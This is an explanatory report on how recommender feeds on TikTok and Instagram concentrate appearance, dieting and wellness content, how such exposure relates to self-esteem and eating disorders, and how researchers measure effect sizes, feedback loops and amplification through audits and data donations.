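# Recommended feeds, self-esteem and mental health: appearance, self-improvement and wellness content

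## What is a recommended feed, and what kinds of harm are in question?

A recommended feed is a stream of posts that software, called a recommender system, selects and orders separately for each user of a social media app. The system predicts how the user will respond to each available post and puts the posts with the best predicted responses near the top. TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Facebook all use such systems. Many of the posts concern how people look, eat, exercise or cope, and for some users these subjects take up much of the feed. Researchers, parents and courts have asked whether such a feed makes people think worse of themselves and whether it can make them ill.

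### From followed accounts to recommendation

The older kind of feed listed posts from the accounts a user chose to follow, newest first, with no need for prediction. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explains in *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works* (2021) that the app worked this way when it launched in 2010. Two people who followed the same accounts saw the same posts, and anyone who tired of a subject could unfollow the accounts that posted about it.

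This arrangement worked less well as people followed more accounts. By 2016, Mosseri writes, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections. Instagram then began ranking posts by predicted interest. This changed the order of posts much more than their source, and as late as June 2021 the vast majority of what people saw in the main feed still came from accounts they followed.

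From the start, TikTok's central feature, the For You page, has recommended videos from across the app, whoever posted them. In the antitrust ruling *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and that users spend more than 70% of their TikTok time on this page. The company first explained the page publicly in June 2020, according to Tubefilter's *In A First, TikTok Lifts Veil On Inner-Workings Of #ForYou Page Algorithm* (2020). In a later version of that explanation, TikTok (2023) lists the main inputs: what the user likes, shares, follows and comments on, details of the video such as its caption and sound, and, with less weight, language and device settings. Watching a longer video to the end counts as a strong sign of interest. A creator's follower count is not a direct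 factor. A new user who picks no topics gets a selection of popular videos, and the user's first likes, comments and replays shape the next batch.

So a TikTok feed can become personal without the user following anyone or deliberately choosing anything. The system records watch time, a passive signal, whether or not the user means to express a preference. The resulting videos produce more watch time to record, so the process can reinforce itself.

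Instagram moved in the same direction within a few years. It added Reels, a stream of short recommended videos, in 2020. In April 2022 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Instagram's owner Meta, told investors of "a major shift in feeds" towards posts that AI recommends (Meta, *First Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call*, 2022). That July, AI recommended about 15% of the content in a person's Facebook or Instagram feed, and Zuckerberg planned to double the amount by the end of 2023 (Fortune, 2022). By May 2023, Instagram's main feed also included posts from accounts the user did not follow (Mosseri, *Instagram Ranking Explained*, 2023).

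The District Court found that in January 2025 Americans spent 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends and most of their time on Reels. The 7% excludes content from celebrities, brands and other accounts that people follow but that are not friends. The court also treats all Reels as coming from accounts the user does not follow, whereas Mosseri said in 2023 that "the majority" did. On either description, recommendation had become the main way that Instagram fills people's time.

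The shift therefore ran from about 2018, when TikTok reached the United States, to about 2023, when recommended posts were an established part of Instagram's main feed. A 2017 survey of Instagram users, for example, concerns a feed of accounts that people had mostly chosen themselves, so its results may not apply to the present app.

Instagram still offers a "Following" view, which shows posts from the last 30 days in time order. TikTok has separate Following and Friends feeds, although Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok* reports that recommendation algorithms run behind those too. The systems now have much fuller descriptions of what they recommend. In 2021 Mosseri said that Instagram grouped related posts "without us necessarily understanding what each post is about". By mid-2026 a language model was analysing every public Reels and Feed post for topic and tone, according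 to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). So Meta can now, at least in principle, measure how much of a person's Instagram feed is about dieting.

### What counts as harm

In this debate, "harm" covers several conditions that vary widely in seriousness. Self-esteem is a person's overall sense of their own worth. Body image is a person's perceptions, thoughts and feelings about their own body. Body dissatisfaction is the negative part of body image, often a perceived gap between the body a person has and the one they want. None of these is an illness, and many healthy people dislike something about their looks.

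An eating disorder is an illness in which a persistent disturbance of eating, usually accompanied by distress about food, weight or shape, damages health or daily life. Anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa and binge-eating disorder are the best known. Clinical depression is low mood or loss of interest, together with symptoms such as fatigue, poor sleep and feelings of worthlessness. Anxiety is worry and tension about what might happen. It becomes generalised anxiety disorder when the worry is excessive, hard to control and present on most days for about six months.

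Researchers measure all of these mainly by questionnaire. The table gives one common instrument for each, with the period that the answers cover.

| Condition | Example of a measure | Sample item | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale | Agreement with "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself" | None fixed |
| Body image | Body Appreciation Scale-2 | How often "I feel good about my body" is true | None fixed |
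| Body dissatisfaction | A slider from 0 to 100 | Satisfaction with one's appearance | This moment |
| Eating disorder symptoms | Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire | Degree of dissatisfaction with one's shape | Past 28 days |
| Depressive symptoms | PHQ-8 (Patient Health Questionnaire, eight items) | How often one has had little interest or pleasure in doing things | Past two weeks |
| Anxiety symptoms | GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale, seven items) | How often one has felt nervous, anxious or on edge | Past two weeks |

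These conditions overlap but are not the same. Kliem, Sachser and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the GAD-7*, cite an earlier German study in which GAD-7 scores correlated at −0.43 with scores on the Rosenberg scale. People with lower self-esteem tended to be more anxious, but differences in one accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other, so a study that finds an effect on self-esteem has not shown an effect on anxiety.

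On both the PHQ-8 and the GAD-7, respondents rate each symptom from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 24 on the PHQ-8 and 0 to 21 on the GAD-7. Researchers commonly use 10 as the cutoff on both for symptoms that may need clinical attention. Walther, Junker and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023*, report that a PHQ-8 cutoff of 10 has a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.86, meaning that it detects 86% of people whom an interview would identify as having major depression and correctly rules out 86% of those without it.

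Most people above the cutoff may not have the disorder, even though the cutoff sounds accurate. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have major depression. The cutoff catches 43 of them, but it also flags 14% of the other 950, which is 133 people. Only about a quarter of the 176 people above the cutoff have major depression. The rest may well be having a hard time, but a study that counts people above a cutoff measures symptoms and should not report them as diagnoses.

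The best cutoff can also vary between groups. *Diagnostic Validity of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder* tested the GAD-7 among pregnant women and found that the best cutoff was 7. At that score, the scale identified only 73% of the women with the disorder and correctly ruled it out in 67% of the others. This may be partly because the researchers compared a two-week questionnaire with a diagnosis covering twelve months.

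A clinical disorder differs from a passing dip in mood chiefly in how long it lasts, how many symptoms come with it and how much it interferes with life. Under the symptom-count rule in *PHQ-8 Days*, major depression requires at least five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, on more than half the days of a two-week period. Someone who scrolls through fitness videos and feels worse about their stomach for a few hours has had a real and unpleasant experience, but could still score zero on the PHQ-8. Whether many such experiences lead to something worse is a separate empirical question.

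Symptom levels can also change substantially for reasons that a survey does not identify. Walther and colleagues found that the share of German adults at or above the PHQ-8 cutoff for depressive symptoms rose from 7.5% in 2020 to 14.8% in 2023. They note that several collective crises occurred in this period, and their design could not single out a cause. Recommended video spread during these years, but people also faced inflation and the after-effects of the pandemic.

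### How to read an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert their results into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores differ between people. If the SD of a depression scale is 5 points, an average improvement of 0.06 SD is 0.3 points, about what would happen if three in ten people rated one symptom one step lower. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For comparison, women in the survey by Kliem and colleagues tended to report more anxiety than men, and the gap on any single GAD-7 item was at most 0.16 SD.

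An effect that is tiny for the average person can still matter across a population. Suppose 10% of people score above a symptom cutoff and scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The cutoff is then 1.28 SD above the average. If everyone improves by 0.06 SD, the cutoff is 1.34 SD above the new average, and about 9% of people remain above it. About one person in a hundred has moved below the cutoff, or 10,000 in a population of a million, which is a tenth of those who were above it. This result could fairly be called negligible or substantial, so it helps to work out both the average change and the number of people who cross the cutoff before accepting either description.

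The calculation rests on two assumptions that often fail in real data. The first is that scores follow a bell curve. In the German sample of Kliem and colleagues, 47.8% of people scored zero on the GAD-7, and only about 4% scored 10 or more. People who score zero cannot improve on the scale, even if they feel better. The second assumption is that everyone changes by the same amount. An average change of 0.06 SD could also occur if one person in ten changed by 0.6 SD and the other nine did not change at all. These cases would call for quite different responses, but averages alone cannot distinguish them.

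### Three links between a feed and lasting harm

The claim that recommended feeds damage mental health combines three claims: that the feed changes what people see, that what they see changes how they feel, and that those feelings add up to lasting harm. Each can be true while the next is false, and no common type of study tests all three.

To study the first link, from feed to exposure, researchers need a record of what feeds deliver. They can run audit accounts, which involve no real person, controlling how the accounts behave and logging the posts that arrive. They can also ask users to donate their viewing histories, which show what real people saw but not what a different design would have shown them. The most direct test would be to assign users at random to different versions of the recommender system and compare their feeds, but this is hard to do without the platform's cooperation.

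Studies that only catalogue posts do not test this link, though readers often assume they do. In *Tick-Tock, the Time Has Come*, Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 articles on TikTok, eating disorders and body image, including 19 content analyses. One of these examined 1,000 videos under ten tags related to food, weight and body image and found weight-loss content in nearly 44% of them. That figure does not measure how often the For You page shows such a video to someone who never searched for it.

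The natural way to test the second link, from exposure to feeling, is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to watch appearance-focused or neutral videos, then compare the groups' mood or body satisfaction. A difference between the groups is good evidence of cause, but a rating taken minutes after a short clip cannot show how anyone feels the following month. The main proposed explanation is upward comparison, in which viewers compare themselves with someone who seems better off. Of the articles that Kruger and colleagues reviewed, 17 reported experiments or near-experiments. The literature as a whole relies mostly on unrepresentative samples of young women, and it is unclear whether the effects are specific to TikTok or apply to short videos in general.

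Researchers studying lasting harm, the third link, have to measure the same people's feelings and symptoms repeatedly over months or years, and preferably confirm disorders by interview. A one-time survey cannot show whether the viewing or the symptoms came first, because a person already unhappy with their body may seek out dieting videos. Following people over time helps establish the order, but another factor, such as bullying at school, could still cause both.

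In deactivation experiments, which span these categories, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for some weeks and compare their symptoms with those of users who stay. This gives causal evidence about well-being over a longer period than a laboratory session. But people who leave Instagram give up their friends' messages and late-night scrolling as well as the recommended videos, so the experiments measure the effect of the whole platform and cannot by themselves show that the feed causes harm.

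Multiplying the average result for each link can give the wrong total effect. Take two groups of equal size, with invented numbers. The feed gives people in the first group ten extra appearance-focused posts a day, and each post lowers their body satisfaction by 0.02 SD. The second group gets no extra posts and would not be affected by them. Multiplying the averages, five posts at 0.01 SD each, gives a loss of 0.05 SD. The true average loss is twice that, 0.1 SD, because people in the first group lose 0.2 SD each and the others lose nothing. The estimate is too low because the people who see the most posts are also the most sensitive to them. The size of any harm therefore depends partly on whether real feeds send this material to the people it affects most.

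## How does a feed fill with one kind of content?

When a person watches one kind of post, the feed can show more of it, which gives them more of it to watch. This loop can turn a mild preference into a content bubble, a feed in which one theme takes up a large share of the posts for days or longer, even if the preference doesn't grow.

### One turn of the loop

Platforms publish few details of how they choose what to show in a feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe the system at one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users and a feed similar to TikTok's. When a user opens the app or swipes, the system first cuts billions of videos down to several million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts several responses, such as how long the user will watch and whether they will like or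 share the video. It bases these predictions on features of the video, the time and place, and an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that summarises the user's past behaviour. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that reflects the platform's business goals and combines the results into one score per video. It then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone.

The user watches some of these videos and swipes past others. The system records both, revises the embedding, and uses the revised version for later predictions. A typical user of this platform receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more, so the system collects a lot of data on each user.

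TikTok's system appears to work in broadly the same way. In 2021 The New York Times obtained an internal document, which the company confirmed was authentic. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, the document describes a recommender that scores each video for each user and offers the videos with the highest scores. The company's primary goal was to increase daily active users, mainly by getting people to spend more time in the app and return to it more often.

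An experiment that Luo and colleagues analysed shows how much a small change to a feed can affect later use through the feedback loop. In spring 2022, the Chinese platform gave a random tenth of its users a ranking boost for short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one such video had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Yet late-night use in the boosted group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

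The mix of recommended videos also shifted towards games, anime and other categories popular with people who watch celebrity content. Videos about people's looks rose from 1.98% of recommendations to roughly 2.01% over the following eight weeks, a relative increase of about 1.6%. This is a tiny change for the average user, but each user had seen at most one boosted video, and the change outlasted the boost. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had learned from people's responses to the reminders. The celebrities may also have worked as advertising and changed what people wanted to watch.

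### Why watch time can outweigh likes

Every video shown produces some watch time, even if only a second, but most viewers don't press like on most videos. A system that relied on likes would learn slowly about people who rarely give them.

The weighted score can also favour watch time heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system expects a user to watch a dieting video for 30 seconds with a 1% chance of a like, and a holiday clip for 10 seconds with a 5% chance of a like. If each second of watching counts for one point, the dieting video scores higher unless a like counts for at least 500 points, even though the holiday clip is five times as likely to be liked.

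The real weights are secret, so researchers estimate them by making audit accounts behave in different ways. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier audits for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). They ran accounts in pairs, in which one account watched some videos for longer, liked them or followed their creators, and a control account did not. Watching for longer changed the feed most, then following, then liking. In the earlier audits, following had the largest effect, and watching for longer and liking had roughly equal effects.

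This ranking is uncertain. Mosnar and colleagues used TikTok's website, and most of the accounts' likes and follows were missing from the data they requested from the company, so the recommender may never have received them. The results also depended on how similarity between feeds was measured, and TikTok may have changed its system between the audits. Better evidence supports the narrower claim that watching can reshape a feed without any likes or follows. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) set up audit accounts that searched for mental health topics on the first day and afterwards responded only through watch time. Mental health content reached about 45% of the feed when the accounts lingered on it, compared with 11–20% when they did not.

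Watch time is a passive signal that does not show why someone watched. A person may spend 20 seconds on a weight-loss video because they enjoy it, because they are comparing their body with the one on screen, or because they have put the phone down to answer the door. All three produce the same record. If distress makes a person linger, a system that predicts they will linger on similar videos will often be right, but it may be showing them videos they would rather avoid.

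### A toy model of the rise

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the loop. Suppose that 5% of a feed is about dieting and that the user watches each dieting post 1.5 times as long as any other post. At each update, the system sets dieting's share of the next feed equal to its share of the user's watch time. If the user watches every other post for one unit of time, then out of 100 posts, the five on dieting total 7.5 units and the other 95 total 95. Dieting therefore makes up 7.5/102.5, or 7.3%, of the next feed.

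This rule multiplies the odds of a dieting post by 1.5 at each update, where the odds are the number of dieting posts divided by the number of other posts. The odds start at 5/95, or 1/19, and reach 1.5ⁿ/19 after *n* updates. Dieting posts then make up about 29% of the feed after five updates and 75% after ten.

The user's interest in dieting stays constant in this model. Dieting's share of the feed rises because each update applies the same ratio of 1.5. The posts don't become more extreme either, so the result is a content bubble but not a rabbit hole. The outcome is sensitive to the ratio. At 1.1, dieting would reach only 12% of the feed after ten updates.

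A platform can limit the rise by reserving some places for unrelated posts. TikTok acknowledges that personalisation can make a feed increasingly homogenous, and says it deliberately mixes in videos outside a user's expressed interests. The table shows the result when 30% of places go to unrelated posts and the rule above fills the other 70%.

| Updates | Dieting share, no reserved places | Dieting share, 30% reserved |
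|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 20% |
| 10 | 75% | 53% |
| 15 | 96% | 67% |
| Upper limit | 100% | 70% |

The right-hand column applies if the system ignores how long people watch the reserved posts. If the system counts that time as interest in other themes, the share of dieting posts settles at 10%. Out of 100 posts, the 10 dieting posts then get 15 units of watch time and the other 90 get 90 units. Dieting therefore gets 14.3% of the open places, which make up 70% of the feed, and 14.3% of 70% is 10%. In this model, reserving the same number of posts for other themes reduces dieting content far more when the system also learns from how long people watch them.

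A feed can vary its creators and sounds and still show only one topic. TikTok says its feed generally avoids showing two videos in a row with the same sound or from the same creator. Ten dieting videos in a row would satisfy that rule if each had a different creator and sound.

Real feeds differ from the model because people get bored, the supply of videos on a theme can run short, and platforms have other goals besides watch time. How fast and how far a feed narrows therefore has to be measured.

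### How fast real feeds narrow

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran 42 audit accounts between June and August 2024. They assigned 14 accounts an interest in gaming, 14 an interest in food and 14 both. A language model classified each video as matching the account's interests or not, based on the video's description and tags. When a video matched, the account liked it, replayed it one to three times and followed its creator. The accounts watched only 5–10% of each other video. Most accounts ran for about a week and viewed roughly 3,000 videos.

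Baumann and colleagues used a statistical test to find when matching videos began to rise sharply. On average, this happened after about 66 videos for gaming, 93 for the double interest and 140 for food. Most accounts reached this point within 200 videos, or around an hour and a half of browsing. The median TikTok user sees about 90 videos a day, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), so 200 videos would take that user a little over two days.

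Over the full run, videos matching an account's interests made up 67.4% of the feed for gaming accounts, 52.3% for food accounts and 67.2% for accounts with both interests. Once the feeds had settled, about a third of the videos shown to gaming accounts were still about other topics. Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that TikTok keeps some variety in the feed even where it personalises most strongly.

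Accounts with identical instructions varied widely around the averages. Food made up 36% of the videos for one food account and 85% for another, and three gaming accounts saw more than 90% gaming videos. A typical user may therefore keep a varied feed while some users with the same habits get a narrow one, and the users with narrow feeds matter more than the average when assessing harm.

Most people's feeds would probably fill more slowly, because few people like, replay and follow every time a subject comes up. The study also cannot separate the effect of watching from that of liking or following, since the accounts always did all three. TikTok might also treat dieting videos differently from ordinary subjects like food and gaming, either because they hold attention better or because the company limits them.

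*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a second audit, is closer to this report's subject. It studied cooking, fitness and sports betting in TikTok's mobile app, which most users prefer to the website. For each topic, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. It never liked a video or followed a creator. A baseline account did not search and skipped every video.

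Fitness videos made up 38% of the first account's feed and 1.5% of the baseline account's. The figures were 44.5% and 8.5% for cooking, and 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting. So a search and some attentive watching were enough to fill more than a third of the feed with one topic within 200 videos. But the fitness category included general health and exercise, and the study did not count how many of those videos focused on appearance.

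### How far users can turn it back

Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether users can undo this. They copied a personalised account's viewing history onto several new accounts, then had those accounts behave differently. In a first test on cooking, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5% cooking in their next 200 videos. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped cooking videos and 4.75% for accounts that watched each one and then pressed "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no personalisation. The button therefore appears to have outweighed the watch time.

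Across fifteen longer runs, five for each topic, both methods made the topic appear less often. "Not Interested" worked clearly better than skipping in ten runs and about as well in the other five, where the difference was not clear. The researchers then had some accounts go back to watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. They counted a relapse when the account that had gone back received significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart.

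| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Some users may want a relapse in this sense, since a person who starts cooking again may welcome recipes. It is worse for someone who is trying to avoid fitness videos but gives in one evening. Five runs per topic are too few to show how often this would happen to real users.

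The audit accounts rejected every video on the topic for 200 videos in a row, whereas a person might press the button twice, see another such video and conclude that the button does nothing. TikTok also puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it. Kaplan and colleagues therefore accept that the button can have a real effect and still disappoint the people who use it.

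Some topics seem harder to remove from a feed than others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carries a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos from the TikTok histories of nearly 900 US users. For each video, the journalists counted the posts on a topic among the 50 before it and the 50 after it, then compared the change when users watched at least 90% of the video with the change when they skipped it. It took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of one fully watched video about cats or politics, and 2.2 for one about mental health. InsideHook's *Why Do Some TikTok Topics Linger Longer Than Others?* adds that skincare was also among the topics that were harder to remove.

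These figures imply that a user who either watches a video in full or skips it must skip about 69% of mental health videos to keep their number from rising, compared with 57% of videos about cats or politics. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the system works. The analysis is observational. People may watch a mental health video in full during a week when they are also searching for the subject or following people who post about it, and those actions would also bring more such videos.

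TikTok lets users block keywords, reset the feed and adjust how often 12 listed topics appear. Mental health was not among the 12 when the Post published its analysis.

### Does watching show what people want?

So far "interest" has meant that a person keeps watching, which can differ from what the person wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why, and compares the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more and refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

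Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. Whenever a post appeals to the impulsive preferences, the user moves on to the next one. The considered preferences determine whether the user opens the app, and whether they leave when no impulse keeps them scrolling. The model treats the considered preferences as the person's real ones. It also assumes a platform that sincerely wants to make users happy but can observe only their behaviour. Any trouble in the model therefore comes from the platform misreading users, not from greed.

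Four quantities determine the outcome. The average post is worth *v* to the considered side while its interest lasts, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth *W*. After each post there is a probability *q* that the considered side still gains something from continuing. Finally, *p* is the probability that a post triggers the impulse to see another. If the user opens the app, the expected results are:

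- Length of session, in posts: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Value of session to the user: (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the posts that the user is glad to have seen. The second covers the time after that, when the user continues only on impulse and loses *W* with each post.

With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0, the user sees ten posts on average and gains 5 units of value. If the platform finds posts that stay rewarding for longer, so that *q* rises to about 0.93, the session grows to 14 posts and its value to 7. If it finds posts that are merely harder to stop watching, so that *p* rises to 0.8, the session also grows to 14 posts, but its value falls to 1. The platform sees the same increase in engagement in both cases. If *p* rises above about 0.83, the value of a visit becomes negative and the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg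 and colleagues offer this as an explanation for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

The model shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. The only harm a post can do in the model is waste the user's time, so it doesn't account for posts that also make someone feel worse about their body.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that systems designed for accurate prediction systematically favour posts that provoke quick emotional reactions. These reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent across people. Lerman applies this to idealised bodies, which can attract attention through envy and upward comparison. This could plausibly explain how dieting videos might outcompete others, but the argument is theoretical, and Lerman does not measure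 how much of a feed such reactions explain.

The opposing view is that watching is good evidence of value. Time is scarce, other apps are a tap away, and people who get nothing from a feed can leave it. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, the idea that choices show what people want. In the model, longer sessions do mean happier users when impulse plays no part. Luo and colleagues interpret their results in a similar way, arguing that the sleep reminders uncovered an unmet demand for celebrity content and that the extra viewing reflects a better match between videos and people. Users did play a larger share of what the system offered them in almost every category.

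However, most of the extra viewing took place between 1 and 5 a.m., after a message that advised people to go to bed. Usage records cannot show whether those users found something they enjoyed or regretted the viewing in the morning.

Several further measurements could show whether watch time reflects how much people value what they watch. Platforms could ask a random sample of users, some hours after they see a post, whether it was worth their time and whether they want more like it. If people regularly finish dieting videos and then ask for fewer, watch time overstates the videos' value. Platforms could also let people choose the next day's mix of topics and compare that choice with what they actually watch. A third test would track visits for several months after a random change to the feed. In the model, more rewarding posts lengthen sessions and make visits more worthwhile, while posts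 that are only hard to stop watching lengthen sessions but eventually drive people away. This test is the weakest of the three because the model assumes that people open apps deliberately, and many do so out of habit.

Surveys also have faults, since people may claim to want more science and less gossip than they really do. Even a considered wish can differ from what is good for a person. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, might sincerely ask for more dieting videos and be worse off for getting them. Lerman recommends measuring well-being directly, alongside behaviour and stated preferences.

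### Amplification compared with what?

Amplification is how much more of a theme a feed contains than a specified comparison feed would have contained for the same person over the same period. Its size depends heavily on how it is calculated. In the figures from Kaplan and colleagues, the system amplified fitness about 25 times (38% against 1.5%) and cooking about five times (44.5% against 8.5%), but the increases in percentage points were almost equal, at 36.5 and 36. The fitness ratio is also fragile, because only three of the baseline account's 200 videos were about fitness, and three more would have halved the ratio.

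The baseline account is a harder problem. It skipped every video, which few people do on TikTok, and skipping is itself a signal to the recommender. It also did no searching, so the ratio combines the effect of the search with the effect of the watching that followed. Measuring what the recommender adds to a user's own search would require a comparison account that searched too.

Baumann and colleagues used two baselines: the rate of matching videos in the same account before the sharp rise, and the rate in accounts with the other interest, so gaming accounts supplied the baseline for food. Food made up between 0.6% and 3.6% of the videos in those gaming accounts. But gaming had filled most of their feeds and left little room for anything else, so this baseline makes the amplification of food look larger than it would against an ordinary mixed feed. The researchers had also planned to run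 neutral accounts, but TikTok removed them during the study.

How much a recommender appears to amplify a theme depends on which feed it is compared with. Imagine someone who follows 50 accounts, 20 of them about fitness, all posting equally often. A feed of those accounts in time order would be 40% fitness. If the recommended feed is 38% fitness, it contains slightly less fitness content than the time-ordered feed, but about 25 times as much as the feed of an account that skips everything. To judge whether the recommender is responsible for what this person sees, one has to decide which feed they would otherwise have had. Experiments that switch personalisation off for real users are one way to observe that feed.

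## Are people who are already vulnerable shown more appearance and dieting content?

Two studies have compared what vulnerable users and other users actually received, and both found that vulnerable users were shown much more appearance or dieting content. On TikTok, people with eating disorders were over four times as likely as people without them to receive a dieting video. On Instagram, teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app saw about three times as much content that Meta's researchers considered close to eating disorder material. The reason for the difference is much less certain, because vulnerable people may search for this material and watch more of it.

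### Three ways of measuring exposure

Researchers can imitate vulnerable users, collect records from them, or ask them what they see.

Researchers can imitate vulnerable users by running audit accounts, but an account has no state of mind, so they must choose something to stand for vulnerability. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used the username. It created "standard" teen accounts and "vulnerable" ones, and gave the vulnerable accounts names like those often chosen by people who seek out eating disorder content. CCDH reported that TikTok recommended eating disorder content within eight minutes and a video about body image or mental health every 39 seconds.

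The typical error of an audit is that its scripts don't behave like people. A script that lingers on every dieting video keeps watching when a person would get bored or go to sleep. Its results show how the recommender responds to a pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way.

Data donation avoids this problem because it draws on real users' behaviour. TikTok lets users download a file that lists the videos they received. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) collected these files from 42 people with eating disorders, used a script to look up each video's hashtags, and sorted the videos by tag. They then calculated the share of each person's feed in each category.

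Errors in studies of donated data come mainly from who takes part and how researchers label the videos. Griffiths and colleagues recruited participants through eating disorder support organisations and among psychology students. Members of these organisations may follow more accounts about eating disorders than other patients do, which would raise their exposure independently of the recommender. Labelling by hashtag also misses videos with no hashtag or a disguised one.

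Users' own reports can add what the files don't record, such as why someone watched or how it felt. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 people in the UK aged 18 to 25 with experience of disordered eating. One theme was "View One, See More", the experience of watching one video and then getting many like it. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports on interviews with 31 UK adults who had current or past eating disorders. They had gone online for well-being and recovery content and described repetitive cycles of weight-loss and beauty posts.

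People can describe their own distress well but are poor judges of its technical cause. Upsetting videos are easier to remember than dull ones, so people probably overestimate how often they appear. Users also cannot see why a post reached them. Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports a poll of 1,000 people in France aged 13 to 25, in which almost half did not know that platforms personalise what they show. Someone who doesn't know this can hardly tell whether a post came from the recommender, a search or a friend.

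### What TikTok delivered to people with eating disorders

The most direct evidence comes from Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* They analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia nervosa, and 49 healthy controls. They identified four kinds of video: appearance-oriented, dieting, exercise, and "toxic" eating disorder videos, which encourage the illness. They used multilevel models, which account for each person receiving many videos, to estimate how likely each group was to receive each kind.

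The newsletter article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the results. The table's last column gives each percentage as a ratio.

| Kind of video | Excess for people with eating disorders | Ratio to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance-oriented | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic eating disorder | +4,343% | 44 |

The groups differed much less in what they liked than in what they were shown. A later review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), summarises the 2024 result for dieting videos: people with eating disorders were slightly more likely to engage with them actively, and much more likely to receive them. If likes mainly drove these feeds, we would expect the two gaps to be closer in size. The review suggests that passive signals such as watch time account for the larger gap in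 deliveries. That is a reasonable inference, given how feeds learn from watching, but it rests on the mismatch between likes and deliveries and not on a direct comparison of how long each group watched.

Heavier use does not explain the gap either. According to the review, people with eating disorders and controls used TikTok a statistically identical amount. However, those with eating disorders found it substantially harder to stop, and they compared their appearance with that of people on TikTok more often, by 0.86 SD, a large difference.

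### What a 44-fold difference means

News reports and campaigners often quote the rise of more than 4,000%. Readers can't tell from this figure alone how many toxic videos anyone received, because a very large percentage rise can start from a very small number.

In the 2026 study by Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, videos promoting eating disorders made up 1.2% of participants' feeds on average. These participants match the 2024 patients in number and in the share with anorexia, so they may well be the same people. If the 2024 patients' feeds also contained roughly 1.2%, a 44-fold difference would put the controls' share at about 0.03%, or one video in 3,700, compared with one in 83 for the patients.

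This reconstruction is rough because in 2026 the researchers used a wider list of hashtags, which also caught deliberate misspellings, and counted videos with both recovery and pro-eating-disorder tags separately. Their 2026 analysis also covers about 5,900 videos per person, compared with an average of about 11,300 across everyone in the 2024 study. The reconstruction still gives the right order of magnitude. The most harmful category was a small part of the typical patient's feed and almost absent from the typical control's.

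A category with a smaller relative increase can add more videos to a feed. Suppose, hypothetically, that dieting videos made up 1% of the controls' feeds. A 335% increase would bring the patients to 4.35%, a gain of 3.35 percentage points. The 44-fold difference in toxic videos adds only about 1.2 points. In this example, the patients' feeds gain almost three times as many dieting videos as toxic ones, though a single toxic video may well do more damage.

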